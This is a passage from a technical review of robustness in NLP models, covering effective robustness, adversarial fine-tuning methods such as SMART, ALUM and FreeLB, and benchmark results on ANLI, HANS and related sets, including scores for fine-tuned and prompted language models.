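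In most GLUE-X tasks, models' scores on the shifted tests rose roughly linearly with their scores on the original test. Across the 19 fine-tuned models in the paper's main table, the correlation between the two averages is 0.96, and each extra point on GLUE goes with about 1.2 points on the shifted tests. A method that improves clean accuracy by a point should therefore gain slightly more than a point under a shift, even if it does nothing specific about shifts. Accuracy beyond this prediction is called effective robustness. Yi and colleagues subtract the two scores, which removes the gain expected from better clean accuracy only if the line has a slope of 1. On the paraphrase task MRPC, however, the two scores were inversely related.

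*Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan et al., 2023) introduces BOSS, a benchmark of five tasks, each with one training set and three shifted test sets. According to *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024), BOSS overlaps little with GLUE-X and covers more fine-tuning strategies. Its training sets include Amazon reviews for sentiment, MNLI for NLI and SQuAD for question answering (*Robustness in Large Language Models*, 2025). One of the sentiment test sets, DynaSent, contains examples that its creators collected adversarially, so BOSS doesn't measure domain shift alone.

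Yuan and colleagues tested five established methods for improving robustness and found no significant improvement over ordinary fine-tuning, although some helped in particular cases. FreeLB appears to be one of the five. If so, this is the broadest available test of embedding-space adversarial training under shift, and its result is much less favourable than Yi and colleagues' result. Both results can be right, since BOSS uses harder shifts and the theory gives no guarantee for distant ones.

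Easy shifts also leave little room for improvement. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) compared 19 models and identified 14 common pairings of training and test sets that no longer test fine-tuned models adequately. It found less room for improvement in sentiment and NLI than in other tasks. The NLI tests it still lists as hard are ANLI, HANS, hand-edited SNLI pairs and similar sets that people built to expose weaknesses, not ordinary text from new sources.

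Methods without perturbations can also help under shift. *SAFT* (2024) updates only a small share of a model's weights during fine-tuning. It outperforms ordinary fine-tuning on BOSS's shifted tests in all five tasks, but usually does somewhat worse on the original tests. Like SAFT, the two-stage method in GLUE-X aims to keep fine-tuning from disturbing what the model learned in pretraining, as does SMART's proximal term. Some of SMART's gain on MNLI's unseen genres may therefore come from this term, which doesn't perturb anything. Jiang and colleagues tested SMART with and without each part, but they report only one MNLI score per model, which doesn't separate seen genres from unseen ones.

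## Telling robustness apart from better fine-tuning

A gain on ANLI or Yelp reviews is evidence of robustness only if it is larger than the gain in clean accuracy would predict. The usual measure of this excess is effective robustness, which comes from image recognition.

### Distance from a line

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two models. The first scores 80 per cent on ordinary test images and 75 per cent on images from a new source. The second scores 90 and 76 per cent. The second does better on the new images, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first.

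They settle such cases by comparing each model with ordinary models of the same clean accuracy. They took 78 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, without any robustness method, and plotted accuracy on the new images against clean accuracy. On a logit scale, where $\mathrm{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ stretches the distances near 0 and 1, the points fall close to a straight line. With $\mathrm{expit}$ as the inverse of the logit, the line and the effective robustness $\rho$ of a model $f$ are

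$$\beta(x)=\mathrm{expit}\big(w\,\mathrm{logit}(x)+b\big),\qquad \rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}}(f)\big).$$

An ordinary model has an effective robustness $\rho$ of about zero. Taori and colleagues also measure relative robustness, which is the gain in shifted accuracy over the same model without the method. They want both to be positive, because a method can have positive effective robustness and still lower shifted accuracy. On a test that takes the worst of several neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained image models averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness but −8.5 points of relative robustness. They lost less accuracy under the shift because their accuracy was lower to begin with.

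On ANLI, the SMART and ALUM papers report only a gain over the ordinary model, which is equivalent to relative robustness. They don't estimate how much of that gain better clean accuracy would explain.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained thousands of image models and varied the strength of regularisation, the length of training and the amount of training data. These changes moved the models along the line relating in-distribution to out-of-distribution accuracy, but not off it. If embedding-space adversarial training works like ridge regression, its models should also move up the line, and their higher in-distribution accuracy should account for all of their out-of-distribution gain.

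### FreeLB on new question-answering sources

Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, looked for the same linear trend in language tasks. They adapted over 350 models to SQuAD and tested them on 15 other question-answering datasets, with texts including Reddit posts, Amazon reviews, exam passages and medical articles. Within groups of similarly trained models, a model's SQuAD score predicted its average score on the other datasets well.

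The comparison included FreeLB and R3F, a method that uses random noise where SMART uses an adversary. Neither was noticeably above the line for ordinary fine-tuned models. FreeLB was run with a perturbation radius of 0.6, the largest its developers used for the main GLUE tasks, so too small a perturbation can't be the reason.

The models that rose above the line had seen few or no SQuAD examples. Some were given only the question and passage, and others also had one or four worked examples in the prompt. The best model prompted with examples did about as well on the new sources as the best fine-tuned model, despite scoring more than 10 points lower on SQuAD. When Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-style models on 16 to 1,024 examples, effective robustness fell as the number of examples rose. This fits the idea behind SMART's proximal term, that fine-tuning damages something useful from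 pretraining. But methods that change only a small share of the weights were no more robust here, unlike SAFT on BOSS.

The study could easily have missed a small effect. Awadalla and colleagues judged FreeLB from a plot without giving a number, and a one-point gain might not be visible there. They fine-tuned most models only once, although six runs of RoBERTa-large differed negligibly in effective robustness. They didn't test SMART or ALUM, and they left out adversarial tests. The result is evidence against a large benefit on ordinary text from new sources, but it is weak evidence about text that people wrote to fool a model.

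### When the line misleads

Effective robustness depends on which test set is treated as clean. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on captioned photographs from the YFCC collection. Each group looked more robust when the clean test came from the dataset the other group was trained on.

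Their remedy is to predict shifted accuracy from two clean tests, one for each kind of training data:

$$\beta(x,y)=\mathrm{expit}\big(w_x\,\mathrm{logit}(x)+w_y\,\mathrm{logit}(y)+b\big).$$

In one comparison, this cut the apparent effective robustness of ImageNet models from 3.9 points to 0.6. An artefact of that size would be larger than any of the corrected overall ANLI gains.

The line also depends on which ordinary models are used to fit it. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) uses models trained from scratch on the clean data, after checking that the relation is strong. In language work the reference models are pretrained, so a score of zero means "as robust as other fine-tuned models".

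Sometimes in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy don't follow a usable line. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95 per cent accuracy on tissue images from familiar hospitals scored between about 50 and 95 per cent on images from a new one. BERT's 100 runs on HANS behaved similarly. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can make the two accuracies negatively correlated. The proof covers only linear classifiers, but NLI training data have both noise, from ANLI's unchecked labels, and irrelevant features, from MNLI's shortcuts.

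Adversarial selection makes the relationship between standard accuracy and accuracy on the selected set nonlinear. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a particular ResNet-50 got wrong. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than the ResNet-50 scored near chance on it, while above that level each extra point on ImageNet came with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. Shi and colleagues left the set out for this reason. ANLI's writers selected examples in a similar way. If ANLI's slope were also 8, ALUM's gain of 0.7 points on MNLI would predict a gain of 5.6 points on ANLI, more than ALUM achieved. The comparison is loose because the ANLI models also trained on ANLI, but it shows how much any judgment of ALUM's robustness depends on the assumed slope.

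### A worked example with MNLI and ANLI

Nie and colleagues trained BERT-large, XLNet and RoBERTa-large on the same four datasets. The models score 86.0, 89.6 and 91.0 on MNLI's seen genres, and 49.3, 55.1 and 55.0 on the ANLI test set when its rounds are weighted by size. A least-squares line fitted to ANLI scores against MNLI scores, both on the logit scale, has a slope $w$ of 0.49.

ALUM raises RoBERTa-large's MNLI accuracy from 90.2% to 90.9%, a gain of 0.082 on the logit scale. The line predicts a logit gain of 0.040 on ANLI, or about 1.0 point. A line through BERT and RoBERTa alone predicts 0.9 points, and one through BERT and XLNet predicts 1.4. The observed ANLI gain is 2.0 to 3.3 points, depending on the baseline, so ALUM seems to gain one or two points more than its clean accuracy explains.

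Three models are too few to support that conclusion. A line fitted to them leaves one degree of freedom, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for its slope runs from −1.7 to 2.7, so the predicted gain could range from a loss of 3.4 points to a gain of 5.4. A line through XLNet and RoBERTa alone predicts no gain. Adding SNLI as a second clean test, as Shi and colleagues would suggest, doesn't help, because a plane fits any three such models exactly.

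ALUM's scores also come from models trained on different data. Its 90.9 comes from a model fine-tuned on MNLI, and its ANLI score comes from one fine-tuned on SNLI, MNLI, FEVER and ANLI. ANLI accuracy depends far more on training data than on MNLI accuracy. RoBERTa trained on SNLI and MNLI scores 90.8 on MNLI and 31.1 on ANLI. Adding FEVER and ANLI to its training data raises its MNLI score to only 91.0 but its ANLI score to 55.0.

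The calculation is more useful for each round separately. The next table gives every model's distance, in points, from a line fitted to the three ordinary models, with a separate line for each column.

| Distance from the line | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | +0.3 | −0.4 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | +0.5 | −0.9 | −1.8 | −0.8 |
| XLNet | −0.9 | +1.3 | +2.7 | +1.2 |
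| RoBERTa-large with SMART | −1.2 | 0.0 | +4.0 | +1.1 |
| RoBERTa-large with ALUM | −0.6 | +2.4 | +2.2 | +1.3 |

XLNet, which had no adversarial training, is about as far above the line as SMART and ALUM, and like them it is below the line on round 1 and above it on round 3. The distances are small and uncertain, but this pattern fits the attacked model's handicap better than it fits a defence against human writers.

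ALUM's BERT-base result is harder to attribute to better fine-tuning, because Liu and colleagues trained the control, a longer-trained BERT, themselves. ALUM gains 0.8 points over this control on MNLI, which predicts a gain of 0.7 to 1.1 points on ANLI, but the actual gain is 2.3. The excess of 1.2 to 1.6 points is roughly one standard error if the two models' errors are independent.

### Is it the adversary?

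Even a gain above the line may not come from adversarial training, because SMART changes several things at once. Jiang and colleagues removed each of its two main parts in turn, using BERT-base on five GLUE tasks.

| BERT-base | MNLI | RTE | QNLI | SST-2 | MRPC (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 84.5 | 63.5 | 91.1 | 92.9 | 89.0 |
| Full SMART | 85.6 | 71.2 | 91.7 | 93.0 | 91.3 |
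| Without the smoothness penalty | 84.8 | 70.8 | 91.3 | 92.8 | 90.8 |
| Without the proximal term | 85.4 | 71.2 | 91.6 | 92.9 | 91.2 |

On RTE, the proximal term alone accounts for 7.3 points of SMART's 7.7-point gain, without perturbing anything. The remaining 0.4 points are about one of the 277 development examples. On the paraphrase task MRPC, the proximal term accounts for 1.8 of 2.3 points. The smoothness penalty alone does as well as the proximal term or slightly better, so on small datasets the two parts seem to be substitutes. Either one keeps BERT from overfitting a few thousand labels. The penalty clearly accounts for most of the gain only on the large datasets, MNLI and QNLI. The RTE result also weakens the evidence for SMART on AdvGLUE, where its whole advantage came from RTE.

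Multi-task training shows a similar overlap. SMART adds 7.7 points to ordinary BERT on RTE but only 1.1 to MT-DNN, a BERT trained on most of GLUE. On MNLI it adds 1.1 and 0.4, respectively. Gains that shrink this much must partly come from the same source, although Jiang and colleagues call the two techniques "orthogonal". MRPC is the exception, with a gain of 2.3 for both models.

The ablation removes the whole smoothness penalty, so it can't separate the adversary from the penalty. A fair test would keep the penalty and replace the adversarial perturbation with something simpler. Two existing methods do this:

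- **R-Drop** runs the model twice on the same input with different dropout masks and penalises the difference between the two predictions. It doesn't perturb the embeddings further.
- **R3F** does the same and also adds random noise to the embeddings. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization with Dynamic Reweighting* (2021) describes it as an extension of R-Drop.

In *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020) introduced R3F, which drops SMART's ascent step and uses only random noise. Counting a backward pass as two forward passes, they estimate that a training step takes the equivalent of 4 forward passes with R3F and 6 with SMART or FreeLB at one ascent step. They report that R3F matches or beats both on many tasks. If random noise works as well as adversarial noise, the gains don't come from the adversary. However, there seem to be no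 published ANLI scores comparing R3F or R-Drop with a matched baseline. NEFTune, a 2023 method that adds random noise to embeddings, doesn't fill this gap because it was tested mainly on instruction following in chat models.

Dropout may also explain how SMART could work with such a tiny radius. At the usual rate of 0.1, dropout displaces an embedding by about a third of its length, several hundred times farther than SMART's published radius allows. SMART's published algorithm doesn't specify whether the clean and perturbed passes share a dropout mask. If they don't, most of the difference the penalty measures comes from dropout, and SMART at its published radius is close to R-Drop. If the published models used the large, mostly random perturbations of the public code, SMART is closer to R3F. In either case, the adversary would contribute little.

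Cheng and colleagues still provide the best comparison on shared tests. In their results, adversarial perturbations beat random noise slightly on MNLI and by several points on HANS. These were probably single runs, but they are the clearest sign in the literature that adversarial perturbations do something random noise doesn't.

*Improving Pre-trained Language Model Fine-tuning with Noise Stability Regularization* (2022) favors random noise over adversarial noise because random noise is closer to the variation in real data. It also cites earlier work finding that robustness to natural noise and robustness to adversarial noise conflict.

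### Ambiguous examples and later rounds

Jiang and colleagues also sorted the examples in MNLI's development set, each labeled by five annotators, by how much the annotators agreed. RoBERTa with SMART beat ordinary RoBERTa at every level of agreement, and its advantage grew as agreement fell. Jiang and colleagues take this as evidence of robustness to ambiguity.

Besides accuracy, they compared each model's probabilities $f_j$ with the shares $p_j$ of annotators who chose each label, using $-\sum_j p_j\log f_j$. They call this the KL divergence, but it is the cross-entropy, which differs from it only by an amount that doesn't depend on the model. Suppose three annotators choose entailment and two choose neutral. A model that gives these labels probabilities of 0.98 and 0.01 scores 1.85, and one that gives them 0.85 and 0.13 scores 0.91 (lower is better). Both models predict entailment, but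 the second is less confident, as one would expect from a regularised model. Rescaling the ordinary model's confidence after training would show how much of this advantage remains.

The gain in accuracy can't come from lower confidence alone. But ordinary RoBERTa has more room to improve on examples where annotators disagree, so a generally better model would also gain most there. The result may still help explain the ANLI results. Phang and colleagues found that filtering a test against a model tends to keep examples on which annotators disagree, so a model that handles ambiguity better could gain on ANLI without being harder for a person to fool.

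The larger gains on ANLI's later rounds are the other main argument for a real effect, but they are weak evidence because XLNet shows much of the same advantage.

Adversarial training can give image models robustness that better clean accuracy doesn't explain, at least on some shifts. Taori and colleagues found almost no correlation between resistance to small pixel attacks and effective robustness on a new collection of ImageNet photographs ($r=-0.05$). But on drawings, sculptures and other renditions of the same objects, one adversarially trained model had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7. There seems to be no comparable result for text.

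### An experiment that would decide it

The experiment needs four versions of RoBERTa-large, all fine-tuned without the proximal term on SNLI, MNLI, FEVER and the same mixture of ANLI rounds.

| Version | Consistency penalty | Perturbation of the embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no | none |
| Dropout only | yes | none |
| Random noise | yes | random, same length as the adversary's |
| Adversarial | yes | found by gradient ascent |

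Each version should get the same number of tuning runs, say 20. The settings that do best on development data should then be run with ten new seeds. The total scores of the three ordinary RoBERTa models that Nie and colleagues published have a standard deviation of about 0.9 points. If seeds vary that much, ten runs per version give a standard error of 0.4 for the difference between two versions, which is precise enough to detect a gain of about one point. The team should publish every prediction and report ANLI-E and hypothesis-only scores.

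To measure effective robustness, the team would also need a few dozen ordinary models trained on the same four datasets, with different architectures, training times and amounts of data. Some should be unrelated to the attacked models. If these models' in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracies don't fall along a line, the team should say so and rely on the comparison with the noise version.

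The last stage is a blind contest of the kind Bowman and Dahl favour. Writers attack the ordinary, random-noise and adversarial versions of the model in random order, and other workers check the labels. The random-noise version should have about the same clean accuracy as the adversarial one, so any difference between those two in the contest would be hard to attribute to better fine-tuning.

In ANLI's round 2, 8.1 per cent of attempts produced a confirmed error. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 6.5 per cent, a study would need about 4,100 attempts per model, or 12,400 in all. Round 2 alone collected more than 47,000 examples. The writing would take roughly 190 hours at that round's average of about 55 seconds per attempt. Attempts by one writer on one passage aren't independent, so the study might need twice as many, which is still modest.

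If the noise and adversarial versions were equally hard to fool, and both harder than the ordinary one, the benefit would come from better fine-tuning. If writers needed clearly more tries to fool the adversarial version than a noise version with the same MNLI score, that would directly support the claim of robustness to human adversaries.

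## How the gains compare with those from larger pretrained models

On ANLI, adversarial pretraining helps BERT-base about as much as replacing it with BERT-large, which has three times the parameters. Better pretraining helps far more. DeBERTa-large, which has as many layers as BERT-large, scores 18 points higher, and three recent language models beat DeBERTa-large with only an instruction in the prompt.

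### Size, pretraining and perturbations on ANLI

The table gives test accuracy averaged over the three ANLI rounds, weighted by size. Nie et al. and Liu et al. trained the first six models on SNLI, MNLI, FEVER and ANLI. Wu et al. trained the other five on MNLI and ANLI and averaged each model's results over five runs. CreAT is their form of adversarial pretraining.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | All |
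|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 55.1 | 45.0 | 43.1 | 47.4 |
| BERT-base with ALUM | 61.3 | 45.9 | 44.3 | 50.1 |
| BERT-large | 57.4 | 48.3 | 43.5 | 49.3 |
| XLNet-large | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 | 55.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 55.0 |
| RoBERTa-large with ALUM | 72.3 | 52.1 | 48.4 | 57.0 |
| BERT-base (Wu and colleagues) | 55.1 | 44.5 | 42.5 | 47.1 |
| BERT-base with CreAT | 59.2 | 45.9 | 44.0 | 49.3 |
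| BERT-large (Wu and colleagues) | 57.6 | 48.0 | 43.2 | 49.2 |
| DeBERTa-large | 77.8 | 66.2 | 60.4 | 67.7 |
| DeBERTa-large with CreAT | 78.7 | 66.9 | 62.3 | 68.9 |

BERT-base has 110 million parameters and BERT-large 335 million. BERT-large scores 1.9 points higher, but ALUM adds 2.7 points to BERT-base, putting it slightly ahead. That lead comes entirely from round 1, where the writers tried to fool BERT-large. On rounds 2 and 3 together, BERT-large scores 45.7 and BERT-base with ALUM 45.0. These scores come from two laboratories, but Wu and colleagues trained all three kinds of model themselves and got the same result. Their BERT-base trained with CreAT matched BERT-large overall, scoring higher on round 1 and lower on round 2.

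RoBERTa-large has the same architecture as BERT-large, so comparing them shows the effect of more pretraining text. RoBERTa-large scores 5.7 points higher, or 4.4 if Nie and colleagues' printed total of 53.7 is correct. That gain is about twice what ALUM adds to either BERT-base or RoBERTa-large.

DeBERTa-large scores 18.5 points higher than BERT-large on ANLI. The gain is between 17 and 20 points on every round, so it can't be explained by annotators having targeted one particular model. DeBERTa-large is not much larger than BERT-large. *DeBERTa* (2020) groups it with BERT-large, RoBERTa-large and XLNet-large as models of similar structure, with 24 layers and a width of 1,024. It also beat Megatron-1.3B, a model three times its size, on three of four benchmarks. Among fine-tuned models of this generation, parameter count was a poor guide to ANLI scores.

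The 67.7 should be treated with caution because the Wizwand list that includes ASA gives an ordinary DeBERTa-large only 57.6 on the ANLI test set. The two scores may come from different releases of DeBERTa or from different training data, but the ten-point gap between baselines with the same name is several times the gain from any adversarial method.

Adversarial pretraining removes a similar share of each baseline's errors. ALUM removes 4.4 per cent of the errors of the longer-trained BERT-base, and 4.4 per cent of RoBERTa-large's if the baseline is 55.0. CreAT removes 4.3 per cent of BERT-base's errors and 3.7 per cent of DeBERTa-large's. Replacing BERT-base with DeBERTa-large removes far more, 39 per cent. The two kinds of improvement can be combined, since DeBERTa-large still gains 1.2 points from CreAT.

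### SMART and T5 on GLUE

Jiang and colleagues claim in their abstract that SMART outperforms the 11-billion-parameter T5 model on GLUE. The model they fine-tuned, RoBERTa-large, has 356 million parameters, about a thirtieth as many.

Whether SMART beats T5 depends on which SMART result one uses. The single RoBERTa model trained with SMART scores 88.4, below the 89.7 of T5, also a single model. MT-DNN combined with SMART scores 89.9, but that result uses data augmentation and mixes single-model results with those of ensembles, which pool the predictions of several models.

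| GLUE test set | T5 | SMART, single model | SMART with MT-DNN, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 89.7 | 88.4 | 89.9 |
| MNLI, seen / unseen genres | 92.0 / 91.7 | 91.0 / 90.8 | 91.0 / 90.8 |
| RTE (entailment) | 92.5 | 87.9 | 89.7 |
| Diagnostic NLI set (correlation) | 53.1 | 50.2 | 50.2 |
| QNLI (question answering as inference) | 96.7 | 95.4 | 99.2 |
| WNLI (pronouns, as inference) | 93.2 | 91.8 | 94.5 |
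| CoLA (grammaticality, correlation) | 70.8 | 65.1 | 69.5 |

The mixed entry leads T5 by 0.13 points before rounding. If it had only matched T5 on QNLI, its overall score would have been 89.6, below T5's. SMART probably contributed little to its QNLI score, because an ensemble of ordinary RoBERTa models scores 98.9 on that task.

The single SMART model scores higher than T5 on three of GLUE's nine tasks (sentiment, paraphrase and sentence similarity). T5 scores higher on the other six, including MNLI and RTE, and on the diagnostic set. MNLI, RTE and the diagnostic set are the closest to ANLI, but Jiang and colleagues didn't test T5 on ANLI.

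FreeLB's ensemble comes within about a point of a model thirty times larger, which is still impressive, but most of that result comes from ordinary RoBERTa, whose ensemble scores 88.5 to FreeLB's 88.8. Parameter counts can also be a poor guide to computation. ALBERT, another entry in the same comparison, has 235 million parameters but reuses them across layers, so it takes about as much computation as a BERT model with 3 billion parameters.

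### Prompted language models on ANLI

Large language models can attempt ANLI without fine-tuning. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction and the test item, and a few-shot prompt adds some solved examples. GPT-3's developers reported low ANLI scores for the model in 2020, and Madaan and colleagues note that hardly any later releases of large models included NLI results.

Madaan and colleagues tested three sizes of Llama 3.1, from 8 to 405 billion parameters, and three Mistral models on the development set of round 3. All six were base models, with no instruction training, and chose among lettered answers. Accuracy was poor with no solved examples, improved sharply with one, and levelled off at around ten. It rose with model size in both families, but no model exceeded 70 per cent.

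Perez, Gabín and Parapar (2026), in *The ROI of Small Examples*, tested smaller instruction-trained models on ANLI round 3, using examples from the training set. They report macro-F1, the average of the three labels' F1 scores, which is usually close to accuracy when the labels are balanced, as they are in ANLI's test sets.

| Round 3, macro-F1 | Zero-shot | Best few-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 45.5 | 50.4 |
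| Phi-4 | 61.5 | 63.9 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 46.5 | 51.9 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 60.0 | 66.8 |
| Qwen 3, 4B | 47.0 | 53.2 |
| Qwen 3, 30B | 60.5 | 64.1 |

Without examples, the smallest models score about as well on round 3 as a RoBERTa-large fine-tuned on all of ANLI, which gets 44.4 to 45.5. Moving to the larger model in each family adds 13.5 to 16 points. Including examples adds 2.4 to 6.8 points, but these figures are a little too high because Perez and colleagues report the best of several prompt lengths, chosen after seeing the scores. SMART gained 5.9 points over ordinary RoBERTa on the same round, about as much as a good choice of examples adds and less than half of what the larger model adds.

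The most recent scores come from *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, in which Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested eight language models zero-shot on the ANLI test sets, asking for one-word answers. They queried the hosted models in November 2026. The ANLI column is the unweighted average of the three rounds, so the released RoBERTa-large scores 56.1 there, compared with 55.4 when the rounds are weighted by size. The last two columns give the share of a model's above-chance performance that remains when all nouns, or the whole premise, are removed.

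| Model | MNLI | ANLI | Kept without nouns, ANLI | Kept without premise, ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | – | 56.1 | 24% | – |
| OLMo 3, 7B | 88.8 | 51.4 | 14% | 24% |
| Muse Glimmer, 30B | 67.2 | 55.6 | 25% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 57.7 | 25% | 33% |
| OLMo 3, 32B | 89.3 | 61.6 | 19% | 30% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 63.6 | 23% | – |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 71.4 | 26% | 37% |
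| Qwen3.8, 27B | 88.9 | 75.2 | 29% | 15% |
| Grok 4.7, with reasoning | 71.8 | 77.9 | 38% | – |

Grok's 77.9 is the highest score in this comparison, but it was tested on only the first 400 items of each task. Its lead over Qwen is just within the margin of sampling error, even if it was tested on 400 items from each round. Grok was also the only model that reasoned before answering. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis switched reasoning off in the others where they could, so some of those might do better with it on. They did not test GPT-5.5, a newer OpenAI model that they used to write other test items, so current models may be able to score higher than 77.9.

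The eight models' scores span 26 points, and size explains only part of that. The two OLMo models were trained on the same data, and the larger one scores 10 points higher. But Qwen, with 27 billion parameters, beats the 32-billion-parameter OLMo by nearly 14 points. Qwen was trained to follow instructions, while the OLMo models are base models.

### Could the models have seen the test?

ANLI's test labels are public, so they may be in a language model's pretraining data. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched the public pretraining text of OLMo 2, the predecessor of OLMo 3, for runs of 13 tokens from ANLI. They found the premises of 72, 71 and 34 per cent of the examples in rounds 1, 2 and 3. The matches in the first two rounds are unsurprising because those premises are Wikipedia passages. ANLI's own writers composed the hypotheses, and only 18 of the 719 long enough to check appeared in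 the text.

Searching pretraining data for exact matches misses reformatted copies, and nobody outside the companies that trained GPT-4o, Qwen and Grok can run such a search for those models. Madaan and colleagues did a similar check on models they had trained themselves. Almost every ANLI example shared at least one eight-token sequence with the pretraining text, but they found no convincing evidence that this overlap raised the scores.

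Memorised test answers therefore seem unlikely to explain the OLMo scores, but remain a possible explanation for the others. Developers may also have used ANLI's training examples in instruction training. That would be legitimate, but "zero-shot" would then mean only that the prompt contained no solved examples, even though the model had already trained on some.

The scores without premises suggest that the language models rely less on writers' habits than fine-tuned models do. RoBERTa-large trained on ANLI's hypotheses alone scored 46.0 on the test set, against 53.7 with the full input, so it kept 62 per cent of its above-chance performance. The six language models with this measurement kept 15 to 37 per cent. The comparison isn't exact, because that RoBERTa trained without premises, whereas the language models lacked them only at test time. Still, a model that has not been trained on ANLI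 has had less opportunity to learn how its writers phrase a contradiction, so its ANLI score is better evidence of inference.

### HANS and edited examples

On HANS, a smoothness penalty also improved accuracy by about as much as one step up in model size. The best version tested by Cheng and colleagues brought BERT-base level with BERT-large. Madaan and colleagues tested six newer models on HANS but give the accuracies only in a plot. They describe a clear gap between smaller and larger models, and scores substantially higher than those on ANLI. However, an 8-billion-parameter model that they trained from scratch had not risen above chance on HANS, MNLI or SNLI after 2 trillion tokens.

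They don't report the two halves of HANS separately, so it isn't clear how much these models still rely on word overlap.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built the closest thing to a contrast set for current models. They took sentences from Wikipedia pages written after 1 September 2026 and had two language models outside their evaluation write one hypothesis per label for each sentence. Each premise therefore appears with every label, but the hypotheses aren't minimal edits of one another. One batch of hypotheses imitated MNLI's style, and the other avoided known cues to the label, such as negation in contradictions.

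All eight models scored between 93 and 98 per cent on the 148 items without giveaways. The items are easy, since the team kept only those where the volunteers agreed with the intended label, and most were checked by a single volunteer. But no model could have been trained on them, and the result shows that current models don't need surface cues to draw simple inferences.

The same set helps explain why Grok scores only 71.8 on MNLI, well below a fine-tuned BERT-base. Grok scores 98.2 on the new items in MNLI's style, so it can probably do easy NLI. MNLI contains many pairs on which people disagree. A fine-tuned model learns from the training data how that dataset's annotators tend to label such pairs, which a prompted model has to guess.

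### Accuracy or effective robustness

For fine-tuned models, the line fitted earlier through BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa gives one way to check whether scale raises accuracy on shifted tests by more than clean accuracy predicts. DeBERTa-large lies far above that line. A model on the line would need about 97 per cent on MNLI to reach DeBERTa-large's 67.7 on ANLI, whereas people and T5 with 11 billion parameters both score 92.0 on GLUE's MNLI test for seen genres.

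This may be because the line is too shallow, not because DeBERTa is more robust. If ANLI accuracy rose as steeply as ImageNet-A accuracy, by 8 points for each point of clean accuracy, DeBERTa would need to score only 1.6 points higher than RoBERTa on MNLI to explain its ANLI accuracy. Three reference models are too few to tell a steep curve from a real change in robustness.

DeBERTa also wasn't clearly better on every hard test. On *LoNLI* (2021), which covers 17 kinds of reasoning with templated sentence pairs, DeBERTa-large was only marginally better than RoBERTa-large when both were trained on MNLI. A RoBERTa trained on both MNLI and ANLI gained 2.9 per cent but still did poorly on spatial, numerical and knowledge-based items.

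Across the eight prompted models that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested, the correlation between MNLI and ANLI accuracy is 0.01, so there is no trend line from which to measure gains in robustness. Part of the reason is that Muse Glimmer and DeepSeek are biased towards one answer, which lowers their MNLI scores. But the two OLMo models, which share their training data, differ by half a point on MNLI and 10 points on ANLI. In that pair, scale improved something that MNLI doesn't measure. This isn't evidence of robustness to human adversaries, because nobody wrote examples to fool either model.

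Ordinary changes in data source may matter less for larger models. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* reports that T5-11B scores 91.5 on MNLI and 90.2 on SNLI, a drop of 1.3 points. On MNLI-Hard, which contains the examples that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, the model scores 88.4.

ANLI's third round remains hard. After a correction for answer bias, OLMo 3 32B averages 74.0, 61.1 and 56.8 on the three rounds, and giving it five solved examples raises the third-round score only to 60.8. Grok gets 22 per cent of the ANLI items it was given wrong. The linguist who tagged the development set found 5 to 6 per cent of its labels wrong or ambiguous, which could explain at most about a quarter of Grok's errors. There seems to be no published analysis of what the remaining errors have in common.

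### What the gains cost

A training step with ALUM needs two more forward passes and one more backward pass than an ordinary step. If a backward pass takes as much computation as two forward passes, an ALUM step takes about 2.3 times as much as an ordinary one (the equivalent of 7 forward passes instead of 3). Liu and colleagues describe the training time as "approximately 1.5 times longer", which seems to mean more than twice as long. As a control, they trained ordinary BERT for 1.6 million steps to match the time ALUM took for 500,000 ordinary steps and 500,000 adversarial ones, so an adversarial step took about 2.2 times as long as an ordinary one.

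Their BERT-base run took 10 days on one DGX-2, which has 16 V100 processors. Continuing RoBERTa's pretraining for 100,000 steps took 7 days on two of these machines, or about 5,400 processor-hours. Each adversarial step took 2.2 times as long as an ordinary one, so 100,000 ordinary steps would have taken a little over three days. Wu and colleagues report that training with CreAT took about 30 hours on 16 V100s for the base model and 100 hours for the large one. DeBERTa-large therefore gained 1.2 points on ANLI from 1,600 processor-hours of training.

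Tuning adds to the compute required. In Wu and colleagues' experiments on HellaSwag, FreeLB scored 36.6 or 39.8 depending only on the size of its ascent step, while ordinary fine-tuning scored 39.4. The worse step size therefore lowered the score by 2.8 points, compared with a gain of 0.4 from the better one.

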